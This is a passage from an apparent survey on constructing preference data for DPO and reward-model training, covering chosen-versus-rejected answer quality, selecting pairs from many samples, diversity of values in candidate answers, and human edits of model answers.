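Two pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Both kinds of answer became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. If they are right, a dataset that compares two excellent human-written answers could harm a weak policy in the same way.

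### The gap or the quality of the chosen answer?

Pan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved the result when the rejected answers stayed the same. Changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Pairs with higher-quality chosen answers still worked better when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed constant.

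The two papers largely agree about rejected answers. Once the gap between chosen and rejected answers is large enough, making the rejected answer even worse adds little, as Geng and colleagues found. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that DPO has nothing to learn from when the two are too alike.

The papers differ more about chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the policy's own answers, and that improving them further helped only a little. Pan and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a policy to write much better answers than the chosen ones it trained on. Tülu's results are evidence against that, at least when quality is measured by benchmarks.

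Pan and colleagues' own formula shows how a policy can go past its data. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of the chosen bear stories end happily, compared with 40% of the rejected ones and 40% of the starting policy's. With β = 1, DPO's optimal policy writes happy endings 60% of the time, the same as the chosen stories. With β = 0.5 it does so 77% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 99.95%. So a weak KL penalty (a low β) makes DPO exaggerate whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, while a strong one keeps the policy close to where it started. Training normally stops well before reaching this optimum.

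The quality of the answers still limits what the policy can learn, because a pair can't teach a skill that both answers lack. Pan and colleagues prove that the loss does not directly push the policy towards an excellent answer that is missing from the data. The policy can improve beyond the chosen answers only if it happens to extend the difference between chosen and rejected answers in the right direction, so it depends less on luck when the chosen answers are good.

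### Picking a pair from many samples

Researchers can create a gap between the policy's own answers by sampling several per instruction, scoring them with a reward model, and selecting pairs whose scores differ. Khaki and colleagues published an early example, RS-DPO, in 2024. According to Pan and colleagues, the RS-DPO results suggested that larger gaps improve DPO, while other studies found moderate gaps better.

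A common way to build pairs from a model's own answers is to score five answers, then take the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more answers would help, drawing up to 200 per instruction from four Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Results did not improve steadily with more answers, and for some models they got worse.

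To find out why, the team treated the 200 scores for each instruction as a bell curve and picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These form 21 pairs. The team trained each of the four models on each kind of pair and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 instructions with an AI judge.

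In most cases, the best pair was a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. With this pair, the instruction-tuned Llama model reached a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than with the usual method. When the same chosen answer was paired with a rejected answer only one standard deviation lower, the win rate was 34.6%. The rejected answer can therefore matter a lot when the gap is small.

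The lowest-scoring of 200 answers is likely to have an obvious flaw, so the policy can separate it from the chosen answer without learning much about quality. The training loss fits this explanation, since it was lowest for pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers even though the resulting models were not the best. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

Their final method uses the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. Drawing more samples therefore improves the chosen answer without making the rejected one more extreme. Results improved with more samples, up to a point. That limit is unsurprising. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five answers averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 200 averages 2.7, so 40 times as many samples give little more than twice the advantage.

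Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five answers as a stand-in for one two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the method's rejected answers are closer to the mean than the kind that worked best in the 21-way comparison.

### Who labelled the pairs?

Most of these results don't rely on human judgments of the training pairs, and people didn't judge the final policies in any of the experiments below.

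| Experiment | Who or what picked the chosen answer | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Reddit summaries | People | GPT-4 |
| Tang and colleagues | A model trained on people's preferences | The same model |
| Tajwar and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | A reward model | The same reward model |
| Geng and colleagues, Tülu | Model size, or GPT-4o in one test | Benchmarks |
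| Xiao and colleagues | A reward model | An AI judge |

A model that always gives the same verdict on a given pair makes an experiment easier to control, but it removes the disagreement found among annotators. When the same model both labels the pairs and judges the results, as in the medical experiment with GPT-4.1, a policy can score well by learning that model's preferences.

Geng and colleagues needed no annotator because a larger model in the same family usually writes better answers. Choosing the larger model's answer agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o's choices gave a similar average (62.9, compared with 63.4). Researchers have no equally simple rule for pairing a human-written answer with a model's, and the news summaries showed that it is unsafe to assume the human answer is better.

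## What can a model's own answers not show?

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. When one model writes all the candidates, the comparisons contain little evidence about answers the model seldom gives, and none about mistakes it always makes. Researchers can add more varied answers, but this usually takes extra labour or adds text that the model would not have written by itself.

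### Rare answers and shared mistakes

If the policy writes an excellent bear story 1% of the time, the chance that K independent samples include at least one is 1 − 0.99^K.

| Samples | Chance of at least one excellent story | Pairs in a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 6 |
| 9 | 8.6% | 36 |
| 64 | 47% | 2,016 |

InstructGPT's annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time. If a model wrote a certain kind of story in only about 1% of its answers, more than 90% of these sets would not have included one. The annotators would have needed to read about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

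The limit is less severe for a general habit. If 1% of the policy's answers worked through the problem step by step, whatever the instruction, a dataset of 33,000 instructions with four answers each would contain about 1,320 of them. A reward model could learn from those, and reinforcement learning, which draws far more samples than annotators see, could then make the habit common. Annotators are less likely to see a good idea that suits only one instruction, such as the key step of a proof.

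*Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes generating answers and filtering them in separate steps before people label those that remain. Annotators could then see the best of 64 stories without reading all 64, but only if the filter keeps it. A reward model used as the filter may discard that story if its training data included nothing similar.

Ranking a model's own answers can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. Suppose the policy leaves the seal out of 90% of its bear stories. In 66% of sets of four, no story has the seal, but the annotator can still rank them. A pair gives evidence about the seal only if one story includes it and the other doesn't, which happens in 18% of pairs. If the policy leaves the seal out 99% of the time, this falls to 2%.

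Annotators may not notice a factual error that all the answers share, because four answers that agree can seem to confirm one another. If they do notice, they may be able to reject the whole set, as annotators could for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. This keeps a bad answer from being marked as preferred, but it gives the reward model no example of a good one. The missing content has to come from another source, such as a person's demonstration, a human-written candidate, or a rubric drawn from a stronger model's answers.

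### How much narrower are models' answers than people's preferences?

A model's answers can also be too alike even when none of them contains a mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, annotators' choices can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

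The team, mostly from Meta, measured this gap on two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

To check that these dimensions mattered for chatbots, the researchers first ran a small study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants could describe a better answer if they liked none of those offered, and they wrote their own preferred answers to four instructions. This is useful because choosing among existing answers can't show what is missing from all of them.

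The main survey covered 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. Three were hand-picked to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged the scores for each person.

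The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular-rational, and more or less self-expressive, than the balanced one. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on the hand-picked answers 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

In all five countries, people's scores spread widely around the balanced point, with similar distributions. Almost all of the models' English answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

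Many people who could choose something different still preferred Llama's ordinary answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, while random picking among the four answers would give 25%. The main analysis leaves out all of these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked answers, which made the options unbalanced. The 41% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike what models write.

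Some of the spread among people must also be due to chance. About 70% of the requests tested these two dimensions, so a participant saw about seven for each if the two were equally common. After removing the default choices, an American would have about three left. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-picked answers would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The models' scores are averages over many more requests, which is enough to make them vary less. But chance can't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

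### Asking the model for different answers

Zhang and colleagues checked sets of four answers, the most that annotators usually see. With ordinary sampling, averaged over the models, only 15% of sets had at least one traditional answer and 30% had at least one survival answer. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, the 15% figure would mean that about 4% of answers were traditional.

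The models could write such answers but seldom did so by default. The team therefore asked a model to write all four together and "represent diverse values". Each answer depends on the ones before it, so a secular first answer makes a second secular answer less likely. The researchers call this negatively-correlated sampling. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

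To test whether this changes what a model learns, the team took about 5,500 opening messages from PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 21 models, and built three datasets with the same messages but different candidate answers. For each of the four values, GPT-4o labelled the answer that expressed it most as "chosen". The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A win rate of 50% means that, by GPT-4o's ratings, the trained model was no closer to the intended value than the original.

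| Value to learn | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Varied candidates helped even with the values that models already express. A comparison teaches through contrast, and four secular answers offer little of it.

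Reinforcement learning didn't remove the problem, even though it lets the policy write new answers. In another experiment, GPT-4o scored the policy's new answers against ones from the dataset. When the same Llama model was trained towards traditional values, its win rate reached 51.2% with ordinary candidates and 82.7% with varied ones. With varied candidates, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers had already raised the win rate to 69.6% before reinforcement learning began. The fine-tuning probably made traditional answers common enough for the policy to produce them during reinforcement learning and be rewarded for them.

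This comparison was fair because both runs used the same KL penalty. In most of the other reinforcement learning runs with this model, the penalty was four times as strong for ordinary candidates, which held those policies closer to where they started. The team had raised the penalty because, with weaker ones, models trained on the original PRISM answers collapsed into replying "no" to almost everything.

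GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues defend this as a way to isolate the effect of the candidate answers. The win rates therefore measure how far a model moved towards a value, not whether its answers were good or whether people would have preferred them.

The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Llama 3.3 wrote the answers, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators followed their own opinions instead of a common standard. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 shared instructions, so researchers can see where people disagree. For the first message in each conversation, annotators saw three varied answers and one ordinary one. For later messages, all four answers were varied.

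Even when the policy generates these varied answers, they aren't quite on-policy, because the prompt includes an instruction that ordinary users don't give. Without that instruction, the policy might almost never generate some of them. A reward model trained on them may therefore be less accurate on the small differences between the policy's usual answers. The wording of the instruction also determines how the answers differ. Asking for diverse values may produce a religious reply to someone who is grieving, but it is unlikely to produce a better proof.

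### Does a higher temperature or a larger pool help?

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make samples differ, but it makes every unlikely word more probable, including the bad ones. Suppose an excellent bear story depends on one unusual choice that the policy makes 1% of the time, and each of the story's 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake.

| Temperature | Stories with the unusual choice | Stories with no mistakes | Stories with the choice and no mistakes |
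|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 82% | 0.82% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 14% | 0.61% |

The higher temperature makes the unusual choice more than four times as common, but good stories that contain it become rarer. A moderate increase might still help if mistakes are less likely than they are here or if the answers are short.

Temperature can also change the wording of an answer without changing its substance. Zhang and colleagues compared several temperatures up to 1 and found that the range of values models expressed did not steadily increase with temperature.

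Answers from several checkpoints or models can differ in ways that one policy's samples don't. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta collected candidates from models trained with different data mixtures and methods, partly so that the models would have different strengths, such as programming. But adding models helps only to the extent that they differ. In the PRISM experiment, using 21 models instead of one raised the win rate by 7 points for traditional values and 11 for survival values, while asking a single model for varied answers raised it by about 30 points for each.

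Using a pool of models also makes most of the answers off-policy, and the reward model could learn which model wrote an answer instead of how good it is. Researchers could avoid the second problem by drawing both answers in a pair from the same model, though the answers in each pair would then vary less.

The language of the instruction can also affect what a model writes. Some models expressed more traditional and survival values in Hindi than in English. When asked in English for an introduction to an essay on the importance of Wikipedia, one Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement, but when asked in Hindi it wrote about free access, accuracy and saving time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that translating answers between languages could add variety, but they did not test this.

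### More answers or more instructions?

Even when extra samples take very little compute to generate, people have to read them. A team whose annotators can read 48,000 answers could show them two answers to each of 24,000 instructions or four answers to each of 12,000.

Using four answers per instruction instead of two makes little difference to how many rare answers annotators see. If 1% of answers are excellent, both plans should produce about 480 of them. But with four, the annotator compares each excellent answer with three others instead of one.

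Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this choice in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each instruction came with two answers, and they added two more from older models, Curie and Alpaca. They trained small models with a method called PRO, which learns directly from a whole ranking, and scored the small models' answers with a separate reward model.

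| Instructions | Answers to each | Pairs in the rankings | Score, OPT (1.3 billion parameters) | Score, LLaMA (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 55.3 | 57.5 |

Adding more answers per instruction raised scores more than adding more instructions. The starting point was 12,000 instructions with two answers each. Doubling the number of instructions raised OPT's score by 1.0 and LLaMA's by 0.6, while doubling the number of answers per instruction raised them by 2.5 and 3.0. With an eighth of the data, four answers per instruction again did better than two, but three did not always. GPT-4 also judged the LLaMA models' answers to be better when the models were trained on longer rankings.

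Supervised fine-tuning on only the top-ranked answer showed the same pattern. That method ignores the rest of the ranking, so part of the benefit comes from a better top answer. The best of four answers tends to be better than the best of two.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how to spend money on human annotators. Song and colleagues had a reward model rank all the answers, and they defined the budget as the number of answers ranked. A person may take more than twice as long to rank four answers as to choose between two, because four answers make six pairs to compare. Longer rankings also included answers from more models, so the wider range of sources may explain part of the gain. The harmlessness and helpfulness instructions were also fairly similar to each other, so a team whose instructions range from tax advice to programming could lose more by having fewer of them.

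Extra answers are also wasted if they are too alike. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated how strongly they preferred one answer to the other on a four-level scale, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained its reward model only on pairs in the top two levels. If most pairs differ only slightly, a team that follows this rule discards much of the labelling it paid for.

### Can people improve the model's answers?

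Annotators can also edit a sampled answer instead of writing one from scratch. If all the sampled bear stories leave out the seal, an annotator can add it to the best one. The original and edited versions then differ mainly in the seal, so the reward model learns something from the comparison it couldn't have learned from the policy's samples alone. The two versions also share most of their words, so the reward model gains less from recognising human writing.

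Meta added an editing step for Llama 3. After choosing the better answer, annotators could edit it themselves or give the model feedback to revise it. Some of the data therefore has three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected, which gives three comparisons instead of one.

Ranking an edited answer above the original assumes that the edit improved it. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve existing summaries with minimal changes, then had different annotators compare the two versions without knowing which one had been edited. The second group preferred the edited summary 84.1% of the time. So if a team labels every edit as the winner, about one label in six may conflict with what another annotator would choose. Some of those conflicts would come from bad edits and some from ordinary disagreement.

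The researchers used these edits to test their reward models, not to train them. The larger reward model preferred the edited summary 82.8% of the time, almost as often as people did, and the smaller one 79.4%. Replacing "loved" with "liked" in a summary about a failed romance raised the reward by 0.82 points. The reward models had learned to detect small changes in meaning, even though their training data consisted mostly of complete summaries by different writers or from separate samples.

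The reward model did much worse when an edit shortened the summary, preferring the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. For edits that lengthened the summary, the rates in the study's appendix are 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people. The appendix's figures, which differ slightly from those in the main text, imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. The overall result therefore looks good partly because most improvements matched the reward model's preference for length.

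The reward model also made mistakes that had little to do with length. One summary described a friend smashing the writer's phone but said the writer had lost a friend. When an edit corrected the loss to a phone, the reward model lowered the summary's score by 0.64 points.

### A dataset of human edits

Wang and colleagues collected edits on a larger scale for HelpSteer3, which contains 14,461 edited answers. Three to five annotators first wrote feedback on each answer. As in NVIDIA's preference datasets, the team kept feedback only from the three who agreed most about how helpful the answer was, because outlying judgments tended to be mistaken. The team used three people's feedback because different people often notice different faults. Someone from a separate group then edited the answer to follow the feedback. Each edited answer therefore required at least four people, so this kind of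 editing is unlikely to be cheaper than having one person write an answer.

The effect on length depended on the subject:

| Subject | Average original length (characters) | Average change after editing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1,715 | +34 |
| Science and engineering | 1,609 | −28 |
| Programming | 2,244 | +782 |
| Languages other than English | 1,141 | −91 |

Editors probably lengthened the programs by adding comments and explanations or by handling unusual cases. If researchers used the edits as chosen answers and the originals as rejected ones, a reward model could learn to prefer longer code. Length would be much less useful for telling chosen answers from rejected ones in the other subjects.

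Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The team had these answers edited again, so each had a bad edit and a good one. The bad edits shortened the original by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues note that deleting text is easier than writing it, so editors who want to finish quickly have a reason to cut. A reward model that gives shorter edits lower scores would often correctly penalise careless edits, but it would also penalise careful ones that remove padding.

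NVIDIA used the edits as demonstrations to train a model that revises answers. In a substantial fraction of cases, the model copied the original unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because people keep most of the original words when they edit, so a model can predict most of an edited answer correctly by copying. To discourage copying, the team built 3,274 comparisons in which the chosen answer was a good edit. The rejected answer was a bad edit in half of them and an unchanged copy in the other half.

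NVIDIA also excluded from editing the answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, which had nothing to fix, and those that most had rated not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. Editing therefore works best when the policy already produces something close to a good answer. An editor who starts from a flat list of events can add the seal, but is less likely to turn the list into the excellent story that the policy writes once in a hundred attempts.
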